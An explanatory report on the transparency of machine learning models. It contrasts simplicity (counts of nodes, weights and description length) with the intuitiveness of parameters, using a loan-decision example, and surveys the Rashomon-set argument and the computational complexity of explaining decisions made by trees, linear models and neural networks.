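# Transparency of machine learning models: simplicity versus intuitiveness of parameters and computations

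## What it means for a model to be transparent

In machine learning, a model is transparent when a person can understand how it works. A model that isn't transparent is usually called a black box. Its users can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow what happens in between. Lenders, hospitals and courts use models to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment or bail. The people affected and the officials who have to answer for these decisions often want to know how they were made.

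Researchers disagree about what makes a model transparent. Some define a transparent model as one simple enough for a person to take in and work through. Others require that its inputs, parameters and calculations each make sense to the person reading it. Anyone can count a model's parts, but someone has to judge whether they make sense. Many small models meet both definitions, though a model can have few parts and still be made of ones that make little sense to the reader. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing the two definitions comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton.

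### The parts of a model

Most machine learning in practical use is supervised learning. A training algorithm takes a large collection of examples, each pairing some inputs with the correct output, and produces a model that can predict the output for new inputs.

Suppose a lender has records of several thousand past loans. For each borrower the records give an annual income, a debt ratio (the share of monthly income that goes to existing debts), the number of late payments in the past two years, and whether the borrower repaid. Income, debt ratio and late payments are the inputs, also called features. From these records a training algorithm might produce the following decision tree:

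- Is the debt ratio above 40%?
  - If yes: is the income above $60,000? Approve if it is, refuse if not.
  - If no: are there more than two late payments? Refuse if there are, approve if not.

The tree has three questions, or internal nodes, and four final answers, or leaves. Its parameters are the thresholds learned in training: 40%, $60,000 and two. Its computations are comparisons. Take an applicant with an income of $48,000, a debt ratio of 35% and one late payment. Her debt ratio is below 40%, so the next question is whether she has more than two late payments. She doesn't, so the result is approval, and her income isn't used.

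A linear model for the same job adds up weighted inputs:

score = 2 + 0.05 × (income in thousands) − 0.1 × (debt ratio in per cent) − 0.5 × (late payments)

The lender approves anyone who scores above zero. For the same applicant the sum is 2 + 2.4 − 3.5 − 0.5 = 0.4, so she gets her loan again. The parameters are the three weights and the constant 2, and the computations are multiplication and addition. Every input now counts in every case. Anyone can work out by hand that if the applicant had a second late payment, her score would fall to −0.1 and the lender would refuse her, although the tree would still lead to approval.

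The figures are invented, but lenders use models of this type. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum like the one above into a probability. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* reports that the company cites interpretability as a reason for this choice.

### Disclosure, documentation and explanation

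In policy debates, transparency usually means openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products run) by what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The score does not measure whether anyone can understand the models. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of large language models, classifies models as transparent when their developers have published the architecture and the weights, which are the parameters of a neural network. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025) points out that open-weight releases tend to leave out the training data and the training schedule. Even a person who has downloaded all of a model's billions of weights may not understand how it works.

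A model can also be transparent without being disclosed. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, consider lenders who use simple rules and want to keep them secret because a competitor could copy them. In one example, the rule refuses anybody with an income under $5,000. The lender tells a refused applicant that the reason was an income under $5,000 together with an age of 20 or less. Everyone who fits that description is refused, but the explanation hides that the rule applies at any age. Zhong and colleagues call such a model interpretable but not transparent. It is transparent in the sense used here, because a person who saw the rule would understand it at once. Disclosure still matters, since an outsider cannot study a model without access to it. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*,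 say that transparency typically assumes full access.

Transparency can also mean documentation, which can be complete and accurate even when nobody can follow the model's calculations. Developers publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how it performed in tests. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of over 32,000 model cards, which found the information often lacking and uneven. The paper's own survey asked 400 users, builders and policymakers about thirteen transparency features, including privacy policies, source citations, independent audits and information about training data. Only 28% of users said that current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. None of the thirteen features was the ability to follow a model's calculations.

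Post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, are easier to mistake for transparency because they concern how a prediction came about. If the lender replaces its tree with a large neural network and the applicant is refused, one method that Lipton describes fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour on inputs close to hers. She may learn from the linear model's weights that late payments counted most. That could be true for inputs near hers and false elsewhere, and the network did not use those weights to compute its output. Some developers train a second model to write the explanations. In one system, the second model learned to reproduce explanations that human players had given, and Lipton warns that its text may not describe the system's real decisions, however plausible it looks.

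Such explanations leave the opaque model unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy. Lipton observes that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in this way. But these explanations are evidence about a model, and they can be wrong. In the loan tree, by contrast, the path from the first question to the leaf is the computation itself.

### Simulatability and decomposability

Lipton divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency, which concern the whole model, its parts, and the algorithm that trained it.

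A model is simulatable if a person can take the input data and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed for a prediction. The loan tree takes two comparisons. The linear model takes three multiplications and a sum. Either would fail if it were big enough: a tree with ten thousand questions uses the same kind of calculation, and nobody could take it in. For this reason Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or trees are transparent by nature, and suggests that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree. He grants that "reasonable" is subjective, though he thinks the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. (That is still a good deal of room. A minute and a week are four orders of magnitude apart.)

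Simulatability therefore depends on simplicity, which can be measured by counting, although the size of a whole tree and the number of steps in one prediction are different counts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the term in a newer sense, to mean how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations, which may be possible without seeing any of its parameters. This report uses Lipton's sense.

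A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a node in a medical tree that a doctor can read as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The loan tree qualifies if its reader knows what a debt ratio is and can see why a lender might set a cutoff at 40%. A developer could replace the debt ratio with an input labelled V7, which another program computes from two hundred items in the applicant's bank records. The tree would still have three questions and four leaves, and a clerk could still run it in seconds, but the clerk would not know what the first question meant. Lipton says that some models with anonymous or highly engineered inputs are not decomposable. He adds that even a familiar-looking weight can change sign when the developer adds or drops other inputs.

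Decomposability involves intuitiveness, which depends on the reader, since a credit analyst and an applicant may not find the same things intuitive. Some researchers want both simplicity and intuitiveness. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) requires that a biologist can carry out the prediction step by step and that every part has a clear meaning, so that the biologist can check it against known biology.

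### Algorithmic transparency

That list of requirements omits algorithmic transparency, which concerns what a person can know about the training algorithm, such as whether it will settle on a single answer. Lipton gives the training of a linear model as an example of an algorithm that is transparent in this sense.

Write $x_i$ for the inputs of past borrower $i$, with an extra input that always equals 1 to carry the constant, and let $y_i$ be +1 if the borrower repaid and −1 if not. One standard way to train the linear model is to choose the weights $w$ that minimise the total squared error:

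$$E(w)=\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2$$

Each choice of weights gives one value of $E$, so the errors form a surface over all possible choices. For this formula, the surface is a bowl. If no input is an exact combination of the others, the bowl has one lowest point, at $w=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, where $X$ is the table of inputs with a row for each borrower and $y$ is the list of outcomes. Two analysts with the same records will therefore get the same weights, and the proof also applies to records that nobody has collected yet. Lipton thinks this may give some confidence in a system that must retrain on new data without supervision.

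A neural network's error surface has no such convenient shape. Developers train the network by stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly using a small batch of examples to estimate which change to the weights would reduce the error, then taking a small step in that direction. The method works very well in practice, but in Lipton's account nobody can guarantee beforehand that it will work on a new problem. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019) attributes the difficulty to settings such as step size and batch size, which are chosen largely by heuristics, although the rule for stochastic gradient descent is itself easy to write down.

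KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), a forerunner of Lipton's paper, mentions that one might also know whether a model is the best in its class. The loan tree may well not be the best four-leaf tree. Standard tree-building programs pick the question that best separates good loans from bad ones, repeat this within each branch, and never reconsider earlier choices. Vidal and Ferry class this greedy procedure as a heuristic, along with gradient-based training. Exact methods also exist, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) includes one, a search for provably optimal trees, among the sixteen methods it compares.

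Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is made. If a greedy program and an exact search both returned the loan tree above, a reader would understand the tree equally well in either case. Algorithmic transparency matters to someone who must rely on next month's retrained version, but it isn't relevant to whether a person understands the finished model.

### Why the notions are not levels

Later surveys often rank the three notions. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write that each class "contains its predecessors", so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Greybox XAI* (2022) uses the same order, with simulatability at the top. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, call simulatability the first level and algorithmic transparency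 the third. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) keeps that numbering but adds that each level encompasses the one before, which, taken literally, reverses the ranking and puts algorithmic transparency at the top. Lipton also uses the word "level", but to refer to what is being examined, which can be the entire model, its components or the training algorithm.

The tree with V7 in it is a counterexample to Barredo Arrieta's ladder, which implies that every simple model is intuitive. Real counterexamples are easy to make. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, describes a tree three questions deep that was trained to classify images of digits using 784 raw pixel values. A person could run that tree by hand, but its author could not see why training had chosen those pixels to split on. Lipton gives a counterexample lower down the ladder. Linear models often need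 heavily engineered inputs to match neural networks that work on nearly raw ones, so a developer choosing between them must often trade algorithmic transparency against decomposability. This trade-off would not arise if decomposable models were always algorithmically transparent.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could reply that a human must be able to "think and reason about" a simulatable model "as a whole", and that a clerk who looks up V7 may not be reasoning about anything. On this stronger reading, simulatability includes some intuitiveness by definition. The ladder then holds, at least at the top, but only because one word covers two properties that an auditor would want to check separately.

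The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has also shifted. Belle and Papantonis apply the term to the procedure by which a model generates its output, and Billa and colleagues use it in much the same way. With this meaning, it is hard to distinguish from the other two notions.

### The usage from here on, and the question

Related terms are used no more consistently. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define interpretability, intelligibility, comprehensibility and transparency separately, but they also treat interpretability as a synonym for transparency and report that researchers normally tie comprehensibility to model complexity. Lipton matches decomposability to intelligibility as one group of authors uses the term. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) goes through his three notions of transparency and then sums up transparency as "clear disclosure" of technical properties.

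From here on, transparency means the degree to which a person can understand how a model itself works. This is closest to what the philosopher Kathleen Creel calls functional transparency. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) distinguishes functional transparency from knowing the code and from knowing what happened in a particular run. Simplicity means a low count of something specified, such as nodes or non-zero weights. Intuitiveness means that the inputs, parameters and calculations each make sense to a given reader.

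In practice, researchers mostly work with simplicity. Vidal and Ferry call it a "widely used and practical proxy" for transparency, and Billa and colleagues rely on sparsity and tree size because so much else depends on subjective human evaluation. The proxy is good enough until the difference between simplicity and intuitiveness matters. Because the loan tree has only four leaves, an auditor can write down exactly which applicants it refuses. But the auditor can't tell from the number of leaves whether 40% is a sensible threshold, or whether V7 stands in for the applicant's neighbourhood. Intuitive parts let a reader object to a particular threshold, but they may also make the reader comfortable with a model that is wrong. This leaves open which definition supports an audit, which supports trust (a word with several senses), and whether they are the same.

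## Simplicity measured by counting parts and steps

Researchers can measure a model's simplicity by counting its parts or steps, but different counts can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### The counts in use

For a decision tree, researchers count nodes, leaves and depth. *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree* (2021) takes the size of a tree to be its number of leaves, and its depth to be the number of steps from the first question to the furthest leaf. When every question has two possible answers, the tree has exactly one more leaf than it has questions, so a limit on nodes is also a limit on leaves, as *Learning Optimal Decision Trees from Large Datasets* (2019) notes. Depth is a looser guide to size. A tree of depth 10 can have as few as 11 leaves or as many as 1,024. (Authors also differ over where to start counting. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems.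 I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) allows a tree of depth $d$ up to $2^{d+1}-1$ questions, one level more than the definition above.)

A developer can also write a tree out as rules. The loan tree becomes two rules: refuse if the debt ratio is above 40% and the income is at most $60,000, and refuse if the debt ratio is at most 40% and there are more than two late payments. The lender approves everyone else. A model with fewer rules can have more conditions. Three rules with ten conditions each have 30 conditions in total, while ten rules with one condition each have only 10. Vidal and Ferry describe training methods that minimise the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules.

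For linear models the usual count is the number of non-zero weights, called the L0 norm:

$$\|w\|_0 = \text{the number of inputs } j \text{ for which } w_j \neq 0$$

The loan score has an L0 norm of 3. The table gives the value of each count for the loan models.

| Count | Value for the loan models | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes (questions and leaves) | 7 | How long any one path is |
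| Leaves | 4 | Whether the tree is balanced or one long chain |
| Depth | 2 | How many paths there are, and how many cases take the longest |
| Rules | 2 | How long each rule is |
| Conditions per rule | 2 | How many rules there are, and whether their order matters |
| Non-zero weights | 3 | How awkward the weights are: 5 and 0.04837 count the same |
| Operations per prediction | 2 for the tree, 7 for the score | Every part of the model that the case doesn't reach |
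| Description length | About 36 bits for the tree, in a code described below | Whether a person could read the code |

Depth describes the worst case, which may be rare. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) analyzes the extreme example, a chain in which each question sends half of the remaining cases to a leaf. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, the chain has 21 leaves and a depth of 20, but a case needs just under two questions on average. Rule lists have this shape, since a user tries one rule after another until one applies. Most users will never get far down the list, but anyone who wants to know what the last rule does must work out which cases the earlier rules have removed.

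### Total size and steps per prediction

Lipton noticed that the size of a decision tree can grow much faster than the time it takes to make a prediction with it. He suggested that simulatability might therefore have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation for a single prediction.

A linear model can be simpler than a decision tree by total size but take more steps per prediction. A complete binary tree of depth 10 has 1,023 questions and 1,024 leaves, but each prediction uses only 10 of the questions. At depth 20, the tree has over a million questions, and each prediction still uses only 20. A linear model with 200 inputs has only 201 parameters, counting the constant, but each prediction takes 200 multiplications and 200 additions.

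The number of trained parameters can mislead even more. Billa and colleagues compare sixteen methods, including k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the outcome of a new case from the most similar past cases. Its only setting may be *k*, the number of past cases to consult. But the stored cases are part of the model, and in its plain form the method compares each new case with all of them.

Which subtype matters depends on the task. An applicant who wants to check her own refusal needs only her path through the tree, but someone who wants to know how the tree treats applicants in general must read another 1,013 questions. Since transparency here means understanding how the model itself works, total size is more relevant than path length. The linear model applies the same formula to everybody, which is an advantage in this respect that neither count measures.

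### Explanation size

Even a single path can be easier to state than its depth suggests. Suppose a path covers applicants who are over 25, under 60, and under 40, and whose income is above $30,000. Its depth is 4, but the three age conditions reduce to one, an age between 25 and 40, so the path can be stated as two conditions.

Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, call the number of distinct attributes tested on a path its explanation size, which is 2 in this example. All of a path's threshold tests on one numerical attribute combine into a single interval, so the explanation size is the number of intervals needed to describe everyone who reaches the leaf at the end of the path. For a whole tree, one can take the largest explanation size over the leaves or an average weighted by how many cases reach each leaf.

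A tree with short explanations might have to ask about the same few attributes again and again, which would make it deep. Souza and colleagues prove a limit on this cost for trees that classify all $n$ training examples correctly. Some tree always has the smallest possible worst-case explanation size and a depth of at most

$$2 \times (\text{smallest possible depth}) + \log n$$

The proof starts from trees that can split on every value of an attribute at once, so no path needs to test an attribute twice. It then replaces each split with a short series of yes-or-no questions about the same attribute, ordered to reach the values with the most examples soonest. The guarantee is loose in practice. With 1,000 examples and a smallest possible depth of 6, it allows a depth of about 22. Souza and colleagues also show that for some datasets no tree is best on both measures.

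SER-DT, a practical algorithm for building decision trees, works much like CART, a greedy tree-building program from 1984. CART scores each possible question by how mixed the resulting groups would be and picks the one with the lowest score. SER-DT multiplies the score by a factor such as 0.97 if the path has already tested that attribute, which slightly favours reusing attributes. It also favours questions that divide the remaining work fairly evenly. On 20 datasets, with trees limited to a depth of 6, average accuracy was almost the same, at 82.3% for SER-DT and 82.2% for CART, while average explanation size was 2.93 for SER-DT and 3.97 for CART.

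The largest gap was on data about credit card defaults, where SER-DT needed an average of 1.45 attributes and CART 4.29, at practically equal accuracy. On a poker dataset, however, SER-DT cut the average from 4.30 attributes to 1.80 but lost two percentage points of accuracy. Some paths were also much longer than the average. In the credit card trees, the worst path used 4.5 attributes on average over ten runs.

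### Building simplicity into training

Developers usually ask for simplicity during training, by charging for size. For a tree $T$ the training program can minimise

$$\text{error}(T) + \lambda \times \text{leaves}(T)$$

where the error is the share of training cases the tree gets wrong and λ is the penalty per leaf. Take one tree with 8 leaves and 12% error and another with 4 leaves and 15% error. With a penalty of 0.01, the larger tree scores 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 and the smaller one 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19, so the program prefers the smaller tree. With a penalty of 0.005 the scores are 0.16 and 0.17, and it prefers the larger one. The preference changes at 0.0075.

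If the lender has 5,000 past loans, a penalty of 0.01 requires every extra leaf to correct the predictions for at least 50 of them. The data don't determine how heavily to penalize a leaf for making the tree harder to read, so someone has to choose λ. A developer who picks the λ that gives the best accuracy on held-out data will get a tree whose size suits prediction but may not suit a reader. Vidal and Ferry observe that accuracy is still the main criterion in most work on selecting inputs.

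Linear models allow the same approach, with a penalty for each non-zero weight or a fixed limit on their number. The lasso, a popular alternative, penalizes the absolute size of the weights instead. This makes training much easier and sets many weights to exactly zero, but it controls the number of non-zero weights only indirectly. Vidal and Ferry report that exact methods have produced more accurate and more interpretable models. They also describe a method for building scoring systems, the short points tables used in hospitals and banks. The method allows only whole-number weights and penalizes each non-zero one. A second, tiny penalty on the size of the weights breaks ties. For example, weights of 2, 4 and 6 give the same decisions as 1, 2 and 3 when the cutoff is zero, and the tiny penalty selects the second set.

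### Minimum description length

The minimum description length principle offers a way to set the price of a leaf without choosing λ by hand. It measures the model and its mistakes in the same unit, bits, and selects the model with the smallest total:

$$M^* = \arg\min_M \,[\,L(M) + L(D \mid M)\,]$$

Here $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the model in a fixed language, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to write down the outcomes given the model and the inputs. A model that predicts well leaves few errors to correct, so $L(D \mid M)$ is small. For a model that gives probabilities, $L(D \mid M) = -\log_2 P(D \mid M)$.

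A simple code for the loan tree might use one bit at each node to mark it as a question or a leaf, and one bit at each leaf for the answer. Each question also needs about 1.6 bits to pick one of three inputs and 6.6 bits to pick one of 100 possible thresholds. The total for three questions and four leaves is 7 + 3 × 8.2 + 4, or about 36 bits. A tree with eight leaves needs about 81 bits.

Listing the mistakes takes about 0.53 bits per borrower at an error rate of 12% and 0.61 bits at 15%, according to the entropy formula $-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$, where $e$ is the error rate. With 500 borrowers, the totals are about 345 bits for the eight-leaf tree and 341 for the four-leaf tree, so the principle selects the smaller tree. With 1,000 borrowers, the totals are about 610 and 646 bits, so it selects the larger tree.

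The penalty for each leaf, relative to the error rate, therefore falls as the number of records grows. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid fitting noise, since more data can support a more detailed tree. It makes less sense as a measure of transparency, because eight leaves are no easier to read when the lender has more customers. The developer also still influences λ by choosing the code, since another code would give different lengths.

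### Why the best small model is hard to find

Once a developer has chosen a count and a penalty, they still have to find the model that minimises the total. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten inputs from 200, and a computer that tried a million choices a second would need roughly 700 years to try them all. Searching for the best tree has the same problem. A dataset with 5,000 borrowers and three numerical inputs offers up to 15,000 possible questions, so there can be more than three trillion ways to fill the three question slots in the loan tree.

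Greedy programs avoid this search by choosing one question at a time, so they can miss good trees. Suppose borrowers repay when two yes-or-no inputs agree and default when they differ. Neither input predicts repayment on its own, so a greedy program has no basis for choosing either one first, even though a tree using both would classify every borrower correctly.

The abstract of Cynthia Rudin's talk *Do Simpler Models Exist and How Can We Find Them?* notes that constraints make a model simpler but harder to find, possibly exponentially so. In practice, it is much easier to train an accurate neural network than an accurate small decision tree.

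Many of these problems are NP-hard, which means that no algorithm is fast on every instance unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even approximate answers can be hard to guarantee. For trees that fit the training data exactly, Souza and colleagues cite proofs that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a depth within a given factor of the minimum if that factor grows more slowly than log *n*. The number of nodes is even harder to approximate.

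NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Exact solvers rely on branch and bound, which rules out whole groups of models without checking each one. If the penalty is 0.01 per leaf and the solver has already found a tree that scores 0.19, it can ignore every tree with 19 or more leaves, because the penalty alone would be at least 0.19. According to Vidal and Ferry, improvements to this method and faster hardware have together made general-purpose solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

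A 2026 program for sparse linear regression runs branch and bound on graphics processors and handles thousands of records with up to 100,000 candidate inputs. For trees, a 2025 method called SPLIT searches exactly over the upper levels, where a bad choice does the most damage, and chooses greedily near the leaves. The resulting trees are close to optimal and take far less time to find. Other 2025 methods search more efficiently for the best sparse tree, or specialise in numerical inputs with many possible thresholds. Rudin (2025) says in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that researchers can now find accurate sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

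Billa and colleagues nevertheless found that models designed to be sparse took significantly longer to train than standard ones, which they call an interpretability tax. The two reports are compatible, because a minute is a short wait for a developer but still far longer than a greedy program takes. A more serious restriction is that the optimal-tree program in their comparison accepts only yes-or-no inputs. Somebody must first turn income into a list of questions such as "above $60,000?", and the proof of optimality applies only to trees made from that list. Vidal and Ferry also report that optimal trees were only a few percentage points more accurate than greedy trees on new data in several studies, and that single trees of either kind are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks.

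### The Rashomon-set argument

Before starting a demanding search, a developer would like to know whether an accurate small model is likely to exist. Leo Breiman, the statistician who helped create CART, thought this was usually unlikely. In 2001 he wrote that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman had graded CART, and that an accurate tree could exist even if CART can't find it.

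Her positive argument uses another idea of Breiman's. He noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class $F$ whose training loss is within a margin θ of the best:

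$$R(F,\theta)=\{f\in F:\hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

where $\hat L$ is the average loss on the training data and $\hat f$ is the model that minimises it. If the best loan model has an error of 12%, the four-leaf tree with 15% belongs to the set when the margin is three percentage points but not when it is one. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models in the class that belong to the set.

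Noise in the outcomes makes the Rashomon set large. For example, two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, and no model can predict the difference. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of the effect to the analyst. Noise makes complex models perform worse on new data, so the analyst turns to a smaller class of models, a larger fraction of which are about equally good.

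Second, a large set probably contains whole neighbourhoods of similar models. Third, if every model in the set has a simple model close to it, each neighbourhood will contain a simple one. For example, lower-degree polynomials can approximate higher-degree ones. The loss must also be smooth, so that a small change to a model can't change its loss much. Under these conditions, there are at least as many simple, accurate models as there are separate neighbourhoods that fit into the set.

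Semenova, Rudin and Parr also give an example in which the complex class contains 100,000 models, 1% of them nearly as good as the best, and the simple class is a random sample from it. If the sample has at least 526 models, its best training loss is, with 99% probability, close to the lowest true loss (the expected loss on new cases) in the complex class. If 5% of the models are that good, a sample of 104 is enough. They admit that nobody would choose a simple class at random, but the sample stands in for a simple class spread fairly evenly through the complex one.

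Rudin supports the argument with a case Breiman knew about. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman that all his own models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data. A colleague had built a neural network with 2,000 connection weights for the same data, and Hoadley's additive scorecard slightly outperformed it. Breiman called this an exception. Rudin had a similar experience predicting manhole fires in New York, where complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

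Rudin limits the argument to problems with noisy outcomes, and says that neural networks dominate vision and language because the input there nearly always determines the right answer. Even for noisy data, the strongest guarantees depend on the true Rashomon set, which nobody can compute because it is defined by performance on all future cases. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests testing its size indirectly by running several very different algorithms. If they perform similarly, the Rashomon set is probably large. That is a sensible reason to start searching for a simple model, but it doesn't prove that the search will succeed.

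Collecting trained models can also miss simpler ones. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) collects 100 trained models per configuration, but this pool includes only models its training procedures could produce. A small tree, for example, would never appear among neural networks trained from different random starts.

In the proofs, "simple" is also a technical term for a class with fewer or less varied models, whereas an auditor reads one model at a time. A polynomial of degree 9 is simpler than one of degree 12 in this sense, but few people could follow either. Rudin uses the more practical standard that a model should fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. She counts additive models as simple, which makes her claim easier to satisfy. In an additive model, the predicted risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off, which is more realistic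 than the constant rate of change a linear model requires, but the curve takes more numbers to write down.

A large Rashomon set may contain many simple models, and these can make different predictions for the same person. The loan tree and the linear score could be equally accurate but make different predictions for the applicant with a second late payment.

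## Whether small models are easy to question

Whichever small model a lender chooses, a refused applicant may ask what she would have to change, and a regulator may ask how a whole group of applicants fares. To test whether small models make such questions easy to answer, computer scientists have treated each question as a computational problem and proved how fast the work of answering it can grow with the size of the model. Some questions are easier to answer for trees than for linear models, and others are harder.

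### Three questions about a decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) considers models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. The loan tree is such a model if its inputs are the answers to its three questions: whether the debt ratio is above 40%, whether the income is above $60,000, and whether there are more than two late payments. The answers are all no for the applicant whom the tree approved earlier. We write $x$ for her answers and $M(x)$ for the model's decision.

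The smallest change is the lowest number of inputs that someone would have to alter to flip the decision:

$$\min\{d(x,y) : M(y)\neq M(x)\}$$

where $d(x,y)$ is the number of inputs on which $x$ and $y$ differ. For this applicant it is 1, because the tree would refuse her if she had more than two late payments, or if her debt ratio rose above 40%.

A sufficient reason is a set $S$ of inputs whose values settle the decision, whatever the other inputs are:

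$$M(z)=M(x)\ \text{ for every } z \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S$$

The smallest sufficient reason is the one with the fewest inputs. Here it consists of the low debt ratio and the small number of late payments, neither of which is enough alone.

The last question is how many ways of filling in the unknown inputs (the completions) lead to approval when the other inputs are fixed. If we know only that the debt ratio is at most 40%, the other two inputs have four completions, and two of them lead to approval. This share, one half, is the probability of approval if the unknown inputs are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Real incomes and payment records aren't like that, so it is not the approval rate among actual applicants.

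Barceló and colleagues call the answers to these questions post-hoc explanations. A correct answer is true of the model by definition, unlike a linear approximation to a neural network. But it may still mean little to the person who gets it, for instance if the smallest sufficient reason is a high value of V7.

### Easy and hard problems

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If the power is 2, doubling the size of the problem quadruples the number of steps. Trying every subset of $n$ inputs takes $2^n$ steps, so each additional input doubles the number of steps.

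A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one might take very long. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for all the others and prove that P = NP. For coNP-complete problems, the roles of yes and no are reversed, so a single counterexample proves the answer is no.

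A #P-complete problem asks how many solutions there are, for example how many combinations of true and false values make a logical formula true. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since a solution exists exactly when the count is above zero. For problems in the class $\Sigma_2^p$, even checking a proposed solution can be hard.

### Trees, linear models and networks

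Barceló and colleagues prove results for three kinds of model: decision diagrams, linear classifiers and multilayer networks. Decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that branches may rejoin. In the diagrams they study, no path tests the same feature twice. Linear classifiers compare a weighted sum with a cutoff. Multilayer networks are ordinary neural networks with at least one layer between input and output.

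| Question | Decision diagrams, including trees | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

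To find the fewest input changes that would flip a tree's decision, a program works up from the leaves. It gives each leaf with the opposite decision a count of zero and rules out each leaf with the same decision. At each question, it adds one to the count for the branch that the case does not take, then keeps the smaller count. The count at the top is the fewest changes needed. For a linear classifier, the program ranks the inputs by how far changing each one would move the score towards the other decision, then changes them in that order until the decision flips.

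A program can use the same ranking to find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear classifier's decision. It keeps the inputs that support the decision most strongly and assumes the worst about the rest. A tree has no such ranking, because the importance of one input depends on the answers to other questions. A program can quickly check whether a particular set of inputs is sufficient, but in the worst case it has exponentially many sets to check. This is true even of plain decision trees, whose branches never rejoin.

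Counting the cases a model approves is easier for a tree than for a linear classifier. With $n$ yes-or-no inputs, a leaf at depth $d$ covers $2^{n-d}$ possible cases, so a program only has to add up the cases covered by the leaves labeled "approve". The loan tree has two such leaves, each covering two of the eight possible cases, so it approves four. For a linear classifier, the program has to count how many combinations of weights reach the cutoff, which is a version of the knapsack problem.

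The difficulty for linear classifiers comes from weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in the points tables that hospitals use, a program can keep a running tally for each possible total and finish quickly. Even when the weights have many digits, it can approximate the count to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Under standard assumptions, neither method works for multilayer networks. The number of non-zero weights doesn't reflect these differences.

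These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, except that exact counting is as hard for a linear classifier as for a network. They don't support ranking trees against linear models. Depth also matters for networks, but ordinary complexity classes are too coarse to show this, because the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Using a finer classification and some further assumptions, Barceló and colleagues prove that the smallest change is easier to find in networks with 6 layers than in networks with 36.

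### Redundant conditions in tree paths

The path that a case takes through a decision tree is the computation itself, but some of its conditions may have made no difference to the result. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, adapt an example from a textbook, a tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a post in an online discussion:

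- Is the post long?
  - If yes: skip.
  - If no: does it start a new thread?
    - If yes: read.
    - If no: is the author known? Read if so, skip if not.

One path to the prediction "read" in the tree has three conditions: the post is short, it is a follow-up, and its author is known. The second condition is redundant, because the tree would also predict "read" if the post had started a new thread. Someone who took the path as the reason for the prediction might conclude that the user likes follow-ups, but being a follow-up can only count against a post in this tree.

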